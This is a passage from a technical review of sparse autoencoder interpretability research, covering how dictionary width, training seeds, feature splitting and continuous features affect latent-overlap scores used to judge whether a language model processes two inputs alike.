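The drop in sensitivity gives a rough idea of how much overlap might fall in Karne's study. Both studies cover a sixteenfold increase in width, although they use different models and starting sizes. Sensitivity fell from 0.93 to 0.86, or about 7.5%. If every pair in Karne's study lost that fraction of its shared latents, overlap would fall from 0.73 to 0.64 between the two Serbian scripts, from 0.50 to 0.45 between Serbian and Russian, from 0.39 to 0.35 between English and Russian paraphrases, and from 0.13 to 0.12 between unrelated sentences. The pairs would stay in the same order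 with slightly lower overlap, and the highest overlap would fall the most.

Karne's work on individual latents shows that average overlap can be stable even when individual latents often fail to fire. Using the smaller dictionaries, he took the content latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and tested them on other versions of the sentence. They failed to fire on the English paraphrase in 7% to 15% of cases, depending on the layer. On the Serbian versions, they failed in 21% of cases at layer 16 and 30% at layer 53. At layer 53, they also missed the Serbian version in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as the one in Latin letters, though the two differ only in script.

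Some misses are not faults in the latent. Karne inspected 60 of the Serbian misses and found the labelled concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the other cases, the latent had fired on the English and Russian versions for some reason the label did not capture.

At layer 53, the failure rates for English and Serbian differ by about 23 percentage points, roughly three times the decline in sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found between the smallest and largest widths. This comparison is only approximate because it mixes two models and two definitions of failure, but it suggests that changing the kind of input can have a larger effect on which latents fire than a large change in width. Karne repeated only the set comparisons with the larger dictionaries, so it is unclear whether the gap between English and Serbian grows with width. If it does, overlap would fall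 faster for pairs that include a Serbian text than for English pairs, and the ranking of pairs by overlap could change.

Karne's result gives some support for using overlap to judge whether one group of inputs resembles the tested inputs more than another group does, provided the difference is large. The evidence gives much less support for judging a single pair, because that judgment depends on an absolute score and on a few dozen latents, some of them unreliable.

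### Separating width from other changes

None of these comparisons on real models changes the width alone. Each uses SAEs from separate training runs, and different random starting weights can change many latents even at the same width. The studies also don't include a measure of how much overlap scores vary between runs, which would be the natural baseline for judging a drop between widths.

With artificial data, researchers know which features are present. Bolik and colleagues generated activation vectors from 70 known features and trained SAEs of different widths on them. They compared the latents that fired when two features occurred together with all the latents that fired when each occurred alone. In sufficiently wide SAEs, the two sets matched closely, as they should if each feature has its own latents. A larger dictionary can therefore make active sets more consistent when the data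 is a sum of separate features. In the same researchers' test with nouns and adjectives, many of a noun's latents stopped firing once it had an adjective, which suggests that language model activations are not such simple sums.

The SAEs needed for a better test on a real model already exist. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries of about 16,000, 65,000, 262,000 and a million latents for four layers of Gemma-3-27B, each with target L0s of 10, 50 and 150. McDougall and colleagues also trained one combination of width and L0 with different random seeds. Encoding Karne's 300 sentences with all of these SAEs would show how the scores change over four widths at a fixed target L0, and whether that change is larger than the difference between two SAEs of the same size.

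## When two inputs stop sharing a feature, does the model process them differently?

Two inputs can activate the same broad latent in a small dictionary but different narrow latents in a larger one. The narrow latents may correspond to a distinction that the model uses, in which case the small dictionary did not capture a real difference in processing. Alternatively, the model may process both inputs the same way, and the larger dictionary merely represents one process with two latents. The overlap score falls by the same amount in both cases, so distinguishing them requires examining how the latents affect the model's output.

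### What split latents do to the output

A latent's effect on the output is easiest to measure in a one-layer model like the one Bricken and colleagues studied, because no later layers transform what the MLP produces. They multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the weights that lead from the MLP to the output. This gives a logit weight for every vocabulary token, which estimates how much the latent raises or lowers the model's score for that token coming next.

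The letter and digit latents for base64 predict mostly the same tokens, but the digit latent has much lower logit weights for digits. This fits how the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits. Two base64 tokens that stop sharing a latent in the larger dictionary can therefore lead to different predictions.

The latents for "the" differ more. In the dictionary of 512, the latent for "the" in mathematical writing raises the scores of general words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In the dictionary of 16,384, a narrower latent for "the" in machine learning texts raises the scores of "dataset" and "classifier", and another, for abstract algebra and topology, raises those of "quotient" and "subgroup".

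These examples support the first explanation, but the answer depends on which output an evaluator wants to predict. The evaluator can treat letters and digits alike when predicting whether the model will continue a base64 string, but not when predicting whether the next token will be a digit.

Different logit weights also don't show that the model has a separate feature for each narrow latent, only that it predicts different words in each latent's context. Suppose the model has one feature for "the" in mathematical writing, with direction m, and another for machine learning texts, with direction t. A small dictionary represents "the" in a machine learning paper with two latents, one for each direction. A larger dictionary may use a single latent with direction m + t. That latent's effect on the output is roughly the sum of the effects of m and t, so it favours "dataset" because of t, even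 if the model handles "the" identically in all mathematical writing.

The best example of the second explanation is still Makelov and colleagues' two-valued GPT-2 feature, since *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no study establishing distinct causal roles for that feature's many latents. But this is only one split in one model, and other split latents may well do different things.

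*C²R* offers indirect evidence that splitting can interfere with causal tests. It trains SAEs with an added term that discourages splitting and absorption. These SAEs did better than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and about as well as Matryoshka SAEs, on two benchmarks that measure how well changing latents removes an unwanted association or affects only the intended target. The improvement over TopK and BatchTopK would be expected if ordinary SAEs spread one causal unit over several latents, but the benchmarks score whole SAEs and do not compare the latents from a single split.

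### Ablating and swapping sibling latents

A more direct test would compare sibling latents, meaning narrow latents that came from the same broad one. The obvious method is to ablate each sibling (set it to zero) and see whether the output changes in the same way. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* defines a causal similarity of this kind. If F is the part of the model that turns an activation vector a(x) into an output, and latent j has activation h_j(x) and decoder direction d_j, then the effect of ablating it is

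e_j(x) = F(a(x) − h_j(x) d_j) − F(a(x))

The causal similarity of latents j and k is the average product of their effects, scaled by the sizes of the effects:

E⟨e_j, e_k⟩ / √(E‖e_j‖² · E‖e_k‖²)

This measure does not work for siblings. An inactive latent has no effect to remove, so e_j(x) is zero wherever latent j is off. After a clean split, at least one of two siblings is always off, so every product is zero and so is their causal similarity, even if both have the same effect on the output when active.

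The paper also shows what is missing. If F is linear, with matrix J, the similarity is the product of two factors:

causal similarity = (how much j and k fire together) × cos(J d_j, J d_k)

For siblings the first factor is zero, but the second is still useful because it compares the two directions' effects on the output regardless of when the latents fire. Decoder similarity can't replace it, because J can map two orthogonal directions to the same change in the output.

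Swapping siblings gets around the problem. Suppose latent 1 fires with strength h on input A, and its sibling, latent 2, fires on input B. A researcher would run the rest of the model on three versions of A's activation vector. The first is the SAE's reconstruction r, the second leaves out latent 1, and the third puts latent 2 in its place:

r,  r − h d_1,  r − h d_1 + h d_2

The score is the size of the output change caused by the swap divided by the size of the change caused by the ablation. A score near 0 means that latent 2 can substitute for latent 1 on A. A score near 1 means that replacing latent 1 changes the output about as much as removing it. The researcher would then repeat the test on B with the roles reversed. All three versions start from the reconstruction because comparing them with the original activation would mix in the SAE's own errors. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both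 Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures ablations from the reconstruction for this reason.

The test needs a control because sibling features tend to have similar directions. If d_1 and d_2 have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the swap moves the activation vector by √(2 − 1.8) × h, or about 0.45h, while the ablation moves it by h. If the output were equally sensitive to every direction, the score would be 0.45 for any replacement at that angle. The control is to swap in random directions at the same angle from d_1. If swapping in the sibling changes the output much more than swapping in the random directions, the model is sensitive to the distinction between the siblings.

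*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports a related test on an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into vectors. The researchers ablated a latent in one SAE and its match in an SAE trained from another random seed, then compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. The error is the squared distance between the two changes divided by the squared size of the first, with both summed over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means the changes can differ by up to half the size of the first.

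A single latent can fail this test just because it is one part of a split. Suppose a child latent has exactly its parent's effect wherever it fires and no effect elsewhere. The error is then the share of the parent's squared effect that falls on images where the child is off. Two children that each cover half of the squared effect both have an error of 0.5 and fail, while a child that covers 80% has an error of 0.2 and passes. The paper notes that one-to-one matching can't follow a split. To compare two widths, a researcher would have to ablate the parent in the small SAE and whichever child is active on each input in the large one. Even a perfect match would show only that the children jointly do what the parent did, and the parent could still have different effects on the two inputs.

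The choice of output measure matters too. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on two one-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. One latent from each fired on abbreviations for the journal PLOS ONE, and their activations had a correlation of 0.98. But their logit weights were negatively correlated across the vocabulary. Both latents strongly predicted the full stop that comes next in such citations, and their small effects on all other tokens were mostly noise. Weighting every token equally would therefore make the latents appear to do different things. It is better to compare changes in the probabilities of tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

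### SAEs trained on the output

Another approach is to train the SAE to preserve the model's output, which reduces the incentive to learn distinctions that don't affect that output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-2 Small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. A standard SAE learns to reconstruct the activation vector. Their end-to-end SAE passes its reconstruction through the rest of the model, and training penalises differences between the resulting predictions and the original ones. Training still penalises the use of many latents. A second version also penalises differences in the activations of later layers, to discourage the SAE from reaching the same predictions through different computations.

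Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs at layer 6 that preserved the model's predictions about equally well. The standard SAE used 69 latents per token, the end-to-end SAE used 28, and a second version of the end-to-end SAE used 37. The standard SAE's latents also had more similar directions. The cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary averaged 0.166 higher than in the end-to-end SAE and 0.04 higher than in the second version. Since split latents usually point in similar directions, they interpret this as more splitting in the standard SAE.

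Some latents fit that interpretation. The standard SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "directed by". In the second version, the corresponding latents fired on "by" or "from" in many contexts. The standard SAE's finer distinctions may help reconstruct activations without helping much with predictions.

A larger group of latents at layer 10 had 593 members in the standard SAE and two in the second version. These latents had no obvious common theme, but all pointed away from one dominant direction in the model's activations. When the researchers replaced the component along that direction with one from a different text, at every position except the first, the model's output hardly changed. Two inputs that activate different latents from this group would have a lower overlap score, even if the difference came mostly from a component that the model barely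 uses.

Training on the output doesn't always give broader latents, though. One group of latents, mostly for the marker that separates documents, had 48 members in the second version and only two in the standard SAE. The evidence from directions is also weaker than the gap of 0.166 suggests. That gap comes from the purely end-to-end SAE, which learned quite different latents from different random seeds and produced very different activations in later layers. The second version follows the original computation more closely, and its gap is only 0.04. Within each type of SAE, nearest neighbours also became more similar as the number of living latents fell, which is hard to explain if their similarity mainly measures splitting.

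### Why latents should not all count equally

Jaccard overlap gives every latent the same weight. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) provides evidence that this can mislead. Mei and Ma rewrote 1,000 English prompts in six ways and recorded the changes in 27 SAEs for eight language models, always at the last token of the same phrase. In a second experiment, they fitted two linear probes, one to the latents of a Gemma 3 4B SAE and one to the latents of a Llama 3.1 8B SAE. The probes classified 1,800 prompts, split into training, validation and test sets, as harmful or benign. The table shows the average overlap from the first experiment and the share of the probes' decisions that changed in the second.

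| Change to the prompt | Overlap with the original | Decisions changed, Gemma | Decisions changed, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence added | 0.38 | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Competing task added | 0.36 | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| Instruction about the response added | 0.39 | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Request put in a labelled format | 0.38 | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Punctuation inserted | 0.69 | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Word replaced | 0.78 | 4.6% | 5.5% |

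If an overlap below 0.5 counted as "different processing", the first four changes would qualify, yet the probes kept the same decision in more than 90% of cases. In Llama, inserting punctuation changed slightly more decisions than putting the request in a labelled format, although overlap was much higher with the punctuation. Overlap also doesn't closely follow the meaning of the request. One word replacement changes "Maya" to "Olivia", which changes who the sentence is about, while adding an irrelevant sentence about an office window leaves the original request unchanged. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different prompts and the overlaps are averages over many SAEs.

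Mei and Ma then looked for the latents responsible for changes in the probes' scores. For each prompt, they selected up to 20 latents that changed strongly and in a consistent direction across several rewordings, then measured those latents on new rewordings. A latent's contribution is its weight in the probe multiplied by the change in its activation. In Gemma, the selected latents had an average absolute contribution of 0.240, compared with 0.022 for other latents with similar probe weights. In Llama, the figures were 0.370 and 0.022.

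Some of this gap follows from the method, because the researchers selected latents for large activation changes. The two groups have similar weights, so the difference in contribution must come from those changes. The informative results are that the changes recurred on new rewordings and that only about 20 latents accounted for 43% of the total absolute contribution in Gemma and 56% in Llama.

On these figures, ten of the weaker latents in Llama would together move the probe's score by at most about 0.22, less than the 0.37 from one average selected latent. Yet Jaccard overlap would count the ten weaker latents as ten differences and the average one as a single difference. It might not count the average one at all, because a latent can change greatly in strength while staying active on both inputs.

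This evidence is limited mainly because the probe is a classifier the researchers fitted, not part of the model's computation. When Mei and Ma reset the selected latents to their original values, about 72% of the probes' errors on reworded prompts disappeared. But they made this change only inside the probe. The model's activations and answer stayed the same, so the result doesn't show which latents the model relies on. The experiments also did not vary SAE width. They show why the number of differing latents is a poor measure of how much a difference matters, but not whether latents produced by splitting are among the unimportant ones.

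### A shared latent does not prove a shared process

Whether two inputs keep or lose a shared latent is weak evidence of whether the model processes them the same way. Hoang and colleagues tested whether a latent has consistent effects by removing it in many contexts and comparing the changes in the output scores. They used Gemma 2 2B and three SAE designs, each with about 65,000 latents. If a latent had the same effect in every context, removing it should raise and lower the scores of the same tokens in roughly the same proportions. Few latents behaved this way in any of the designs.

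Hoang and colleagues distinguish two roles for latents. Value-like latents are tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in. Pointer-like latents support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. The effects of value-like latents more often had some structure, though they usually varied along several directions. The effects of pointer-like latents were mostly scattered, but this finding is based on far fewer latents. In the TopK SAE, for example, the researchers selected 2,828 latents for the city and country task, but only five for copying and nine for a task in which the prompt assigns labels to words.

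Two inputs can therefore share a latent that affects their outputs differently, even if the model processes both inputs the same way. If a latent helps the model copy a word, removing it will lower the score of "enlarged" in one prompt and of some other word in the next, though the model performs the same operation in both. The swap test has this problem too, so with pointer-like latents the researcher would have to measure whether the model still copies the correct word, whichever word that is.

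Sharing a broad latent in a small dictionary is especially weak evidence that the model processes two inputs the same way, because the inputs may differ in ways the latent doesn't capture. Both may activate the latent for "the" in mathematical writing, while other latents, or the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, encode whether the text is about algebra or machine learning. Even inputs that activate exactly the same latents could differ in the unreconstructed part, which can be large. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of activation variance, which could leave up to about a third unexplained. It also cites a study in which removing the SAEs' errors severely disrupted a model of how the network performs a task.

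Later layers can also combine the same latent with different information. A latent for both senses of "bank" may fire in a sentence about a loan and in one about a river, while the rest of each sentence determines what the model predicts. Johnston and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama is more worrying for a safety evaluator, because their detectors could not find a difference when it switched to a faulty rule for city populations.

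## Would a large enough dictionary give the model's own features?

If some dictionary contained exactly the features that the model uses, an evaluator could use it to resolve conflicting results from dictionaries of different widths. Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that dictionary learning with an unlimited number of latents would return such an "idealized set of features", and that smaller dictionaries represent about the same things less specifically. On this view, a small dictionary summarizes the model's features, and each of its latents may stand for a cluster of similar features.

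The conjecture explains why split latents tend to have similar directions. For example, features that fire on full stops in different contexts should all predict a space followed by a capital letter. Similar predictions require similar effects on the neurons, so the features' directions lie close together, and a small dictionary represents them all with one latent.

If a large enough dictionary would give the model's own features, the widest available SAE is the best one for measuring whether two inputs activate the same features. A latent in a small dictionary would stand for a cluster of features, so two inputs could both activate it without activating the same feature.

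Bricken and colleagues had some evidence that their latents weren't just products of randomness in training. They compared dictionaries of 4,096 latents for two one-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. They matched each latent in one dictionary to the latent in the other whose activations were most similar on the same text. The median correlation between matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. But both dictionaries were the same size, so the result doesn't show whether larger dictionaries approach an ideal set of features.

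Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). After using SAE stitching to show that their smaller dictionaries were incomplete, they tested whether the latents of a large dictionary are atomic.

### An SAE trained on another SAE's latents

Leask and colleagues took the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents and trained a second SAE on its decoder directions instead of on the model's activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents of its own, called meta-latents. It had to rebuild each decoder direction d_i from a few meta-latent directions m_j:

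d_i ≈ b + Σ_j a_ij m_j

Here b is a constant vector and a_ij is the activation of meta-latent j on latent i. On average, four of these activations were above zero for each latent. Training went through the 49,152 directions 2,000 times because they make a very small training set.

To find out what the meta-latents represent, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe each SAE latent from text that activates it, and then describe what the latents sharing each meta-latent have in common. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

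They also tested whether a latent can be identified from its meta-latents. They gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and had it pick that latent from five descriptions. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so the test shows that the meta-latents convey the general subject, but not that they distinguish Einstein from another physicist.

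Many of the meta-latents closely matched latents in a much smaller SAE, which had 3,072 latents and was trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions became only slightly worse.

This suggests that many latents in the wide dictionary are compounds. A small dictionary might represent a mention of Einstein by activating latents for scientists, famous people and Germany. The wide dictionary adds a similar vector with one latent, which lowers the sparsity penalty, as "blue square" did in the coloured-shapes example.

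Compound latents can hide what two inputs have in common. Suppose a wide SAE has a latent for Einstein that combines "scientist", "famous person", "German" and "relativity", and a latent for Max Planck that combines the first three with "quantum theory". A text about Einstein and a text about Planck activate different latents, so these latents add nothing to the overlap. If each part had its own latent, the texts would share three of five latents, for an overlap of 0.6. If the model works with the parts, the widest SAE gives the least accurate overlap for this pair.

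However, the meta-SAE explains only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. For directions of length 1, the unexplained part has a typical length of up to √0.45, or about 0.67, which is too large to ignore. This part may contain a direction specific to Einstein, which would help the model predict different words for him than for other famous German scientists. It may also consist of general attributes that the meta-SAE had too few latents to include, or of errors in the wide SAE's own directions. The variance figure doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. If there is an Einstein-specific direction, a narrow SAE misses it, while a wide SAE still hides the attributes he shares with Planck.

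Even the explained 55% is compatible with Bricken and colleagues' conjecture. A meta-SAE benefits from any direction that many latents share. If the model had a separate feature for each scientist and these features were tightly clustered, the centre of the cluster would make a useful meta-latent. People would probably label it "scientist", although the model would have no such feature.

### Two readings of feature splitting

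There are two rival explanations of why narrow latents replace a broad one in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the narrow latents are the model's features and the broad latent is a summary of them. The meta-SAE results suggest instead that the broad latents are closer to the model's features and the narrow ones are combinations that make the code sparser. An evaluator who accepts the first explanation should trust the score from the wider SAE, while one who accepts the second should often prefer the narrower SAE.

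A causal test could help decide between them. A researcher could replace the Einstein latent's contribution with its meta-SAE reconstruction, which contains only the general parts, and run the rest of the model. If the model still predicted "relativity" as strongly as before, the parts would be enough. If it predicted only words that suit any famous German scientist, the latent would carry information that the parts lack. The answer could differ between latents.

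The second explanation also gives a reason to doubt that an unlimited dictionary would return the model's own features. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of attributes. Five independent attributes with three values each need 15 latents, but they have 243 combinations (3⁵), and a sparser code could give each combination its own latent. In Dorrell's theory of optimal dictionaries, this can continue until there is one latent for every data point. Almost any two inputs would then have an overlap of zero. Getting a useful set of features therefore requires something other than dictionary size to stop the splitting.

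Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a canonical set of features, and advise choosing the width to suit the task. They studied only two language models and did not include SAEs as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. They also leave open whether canonical units exist, since a different method might find units that SAEs miss.

### Training the same SAE twice

If the model has one correct set of features and SAEs find it, two training runs should produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia-160M. The runs used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

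The researchers paired each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. Only 42% of latents counted as shared, meaning they had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would fire. The latent paired with it in the other SAE fired on small groups of characters inside longer words. One training run can therefore miss understandable features that another finds.

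The effect of dictionary size is more direct evidence against the conjecture. Paulo and Belrose found that separate runs agreed less as the dictionaries grew, though they should agree more if larger dictionaries approached one ideal set. In Llama 3 8B, the largest model they studied, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. However, a larger dictionary may need more training because each latent fires on fewer tokens, and longer training did increase agreement in their experiments.

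Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how large this effect can be. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M from three seeds, and called a latent stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both of the other SAEs. They excluded latents that rarely fired or had a match in only one other SAE. Of the rest, 15% were stable after 50 million training tokens and 76% after a billion.

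The number of active latents mattered even more. After a billion tokens, 64% of all latents were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. With 256, most latents almost never fired, and only about 16% of the rest were stable. A low match rate can therefore result from short training or a poor choice of sparsity, so it is little evidence about the model unless the training length and sparsity are known.

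More training does not seem to remove the disagreement completely. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match for it, and unstable if at most 5% did. In the main setting, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. As they increased training from ten million to ten billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

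The SAE design also affects agreement. The table compares five designs with the same width and a similar number of active latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work with several limits on active latents.

| SAE design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
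| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAEs agree most but reconstruct the activations least accurately. Their agreement may explain why Leask and colleagues found matches for about 94% of latents between seeds, since those SAEs were also small and used ReLU. But it doesn't show that ReLU SAEs are closer to the model's own features, because a training method can lead every run to the same solution even if the model doesn't compute with it.

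Still, agreement between runs depends on the model having learned something. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed. Automatic descriptions of the untrained model's latents could still score well, so a high-scoring description is weaker evidence of a real feature than agreement between runs.

One of Lim and colleagues' results favours the conjecture. They measured how similar each latent's direction was to those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, although the team had expected them to be less stable because an SAE could divide such a region in many ways. These latents' matches in other SAEs also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 across all stable latents, while second-best matches hardly did so.

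Since split latents usually have close neighbours, many splits may be reproducible. But the runs shared the same training data, data order and objective, so they could produce the same split even if the model does not use it.

### An overlap verdict from one training run

Most overlap scores come from a single SAE, so they depend on one of many dictionaries that training could have produced. Two SAEs with different latents could still give similar scores for the same pair of inputs, so if 58% of latents had no match in another run, it wouldn't follow that 58% of scores would change.

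Unstable latents also make up a smaller share of the active sets than of the dictionary. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, the average unstable latent fired on 0.18% of tokens and the average stable one on 0.44%. On these figures, a typical set of 64 active latents has about 38 stable latents, three unstable ones and 23 in between. Jaccard overlap counts stable and unstable latents equally, although removing unstable ones affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them.

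Other differences between runs arise because TopK SAEs have a hard limit on active latents. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* compares attribution graphs, which estimate how latents at one layer affect those at the next. It rewrites the latents of one SAE as combinations of another's. Only about 20% of decoder directions could be written using a single direction from the other SAE, and the rest were mixtures.

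These mixtures reproduced 85% of the graph's squared size when the second SAE could use all its latents, but only 47% when it could use only the active ones. Adding back the 10% of its inactive latents that came closest to firing recovered 73% of that drop. Much of what is active in one SAE is therefore just below the cut-off in another. A small difference between two inputs can put them on different sides of the cut-off in one SAE but not in the other, which lowers their overlap only in the first.

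Gerasimov and colleagues explain unstable latents by proposing that training runs often find the same region of activation space but divide it differently. The unstable latents from one seed spanned nearly the same subspace as those from another, even though individual latents had no match. To check that this could happen, they created artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 in the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time.

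The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it produces all the unstable latents in real models. Where the mechanism applies, whether two inputs share a latent can depend on how a particular training run divided the region. Overlap that changes with the random seed doesn't describe the model, no matter how wide the SAE is.

### Does the number of features level off?

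Even if individual latents differ between runs, the number of features in use might level off once the dictionary is wide enough. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compare counting features to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. They tested whether the feature count in a small network also keeps growing as the dictionary does.

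They did not simply count latents, because that would give a rare latent the same weight as a common one. Instead, they calculated each latent's share p_i of the total activation across many inputs, and from these shares an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

F is 20 when 20 latents have equal shares, and close to 1 when one latent has almost all the activation. When a latent with share p splits into two equal halves, F grows by a factor of 2^p. Splitting a latent with 10% of the activation raises F by about 7%, while splitting one with 1% raises it by 0.7%.

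The network had 64 hidden neurons and was trained on three parity tasks, each of which was to compute whether the number of ones among four particular bits was odd or even. This setup limits how many meaningful features there can be. Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs with between 32 and 1,024 latents and varied the strength of the sparsity penalty. With a coefficient of at least 0.1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew, though a coefficient of 10 suppressed features altogether. With a coefficient of 0.01, F kept growing over the whole range, which they attribute to feature splitting.

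This result does not necessarily contradict the argument that sparsity causes splitting. A very weak penalty probably has a different effect, because the SAE can then spread one feature over several latents with little increase in the penalty. A stronger penalty discourages this but still rewards using a single latent for a combination of features. Lim and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues both found less agreement between seeds when more latents could fire, which fits this explanation.

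The plateau is the best evidence here that splitting can stop, but it comes from a tiny network with a known task. The SAEs also used the same weights to encode and decode, which can prevent absorption. Researchers don't know how many features a language model has, so they can't tell whether F has levelled off because it has reached that number or because the penalty has suppressed some features. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks under identical settings, because its absolute value still depends on the SAE.

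Even if F plateaued, overlap scores could still change. Enlarging the dictionary could recombine latents without changing their effective number much. Splits among rare latents also hardly affect F, but those latents can determine whether two particular inputs share anything specific.

### Features that vary continuously

The conjecture also assumes that the model's features are discrete, but some may be continuous. Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues in which a group of GPT-2 latents reconstructs the days of the week as a cycle. Researchers call this kind of feature a feature manifold. The position along a curve or surface carries information, and there may be no natural place to divide it.

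Michaud and colleagues studied such a feature by training ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. With more latents, each one covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens. On higher-dimensional spheres, the SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents. Each dataset contained only one feature, so the extra latents did not represent new features.

Their theory treats training as a choice about where to place a limited number of latents. Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss from a feature covered by n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, dividing common features more finely pays better than finding rare ones, and the number found grows only as

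N^((1+β)/(1+α))

They estimate very roughly that α is between 0.5 and 0.7, based on how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope SAEs. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, they found a β of about 0.05. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, an SAE with 100 million latents found three million features.

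Michaud and colleagues also found a strong reason to doubt that real SAEs behave this way. All points on their circle were the same distance from the centre, but features in real models also vary in strength. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. About four latents would then be enough for a circle, however many were available.

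They also looked for fine division in Gemma 2 2B. Fine division should produce many latents with nearly identical directions, but they found few. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined closely, all of those neighbours were dead.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that its trained SAEs rarely represented a continuous concept with one compact group of latents. Usually, many latents covered different but overlapping parts of the concept, so several latents represented the same part. The paper calls this dilution and uses "shattering" only for the simpler case in which each part has a single latent. Dilution can occur without the nearly identical directions that Michaud and colleagues looked for, so the two findings are compatible.

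The circle shows why a continuous feature is a problem for overlap. Suppose n latents divide it into equal arcs, and each training run places the boundaries at random. Two inputs 20 degrees apart share a latent if no boundary falls between them. The probability is 1 − 20n/360, or 78% with four latents and 56% with eight. With 24 latents, each arc covers only 15 degrees, so the inputs never share one. The model's representations of the two inputs stay the same in all these cases, but whether the inputs share a latent depends on the dictionary size and, with four or eight latents, on the seed.

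With dilution, the inputs would share only some latents, so the overlap would fall gradually as they moved apart. The rate would still depend on how much of the circle each latent covers. A wider SAE with narrower latents would give a lower score for the same two inputs 20 degrees apart, and no width gives the correct score.

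## Can an evaluator choose the width by a rule?

An evaluator who wants an overlap score has to choose an SAE width, even if no width is inherently correct. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* treats the width as the researcher's choice, separate from the unknown number of features in the model. The researcher could choose the width that gives the shortest description of the activations, the lowest reconstruction error within a budget, the best benchmark scores, or the best results on the task at hand. Only task results can give direct evidence of shared processing, and only if the evaluator already understands how the model processes some pairs of inputs.

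### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activation vectors to someone else. For each token, the sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly, and the receiver rebuilds the vector with the decoder. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so its cost per token becomes negligible over a large dataset. The remaining cost is the description length. If L0 latents out of D are active and each activation strength takes B bits, the description length is at most about

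L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits per token, where log₂ D is the number of bits needed to name one latent. A wider dictionary makes each latent more expensive to name, but it may need fewer active latents to reach the same accuracy. To apply the rule, a researcher sets a tolerance for the reconstruction error, trains SAEs of several widths and sparsities that meet it, and keeps the one with the shortest description.

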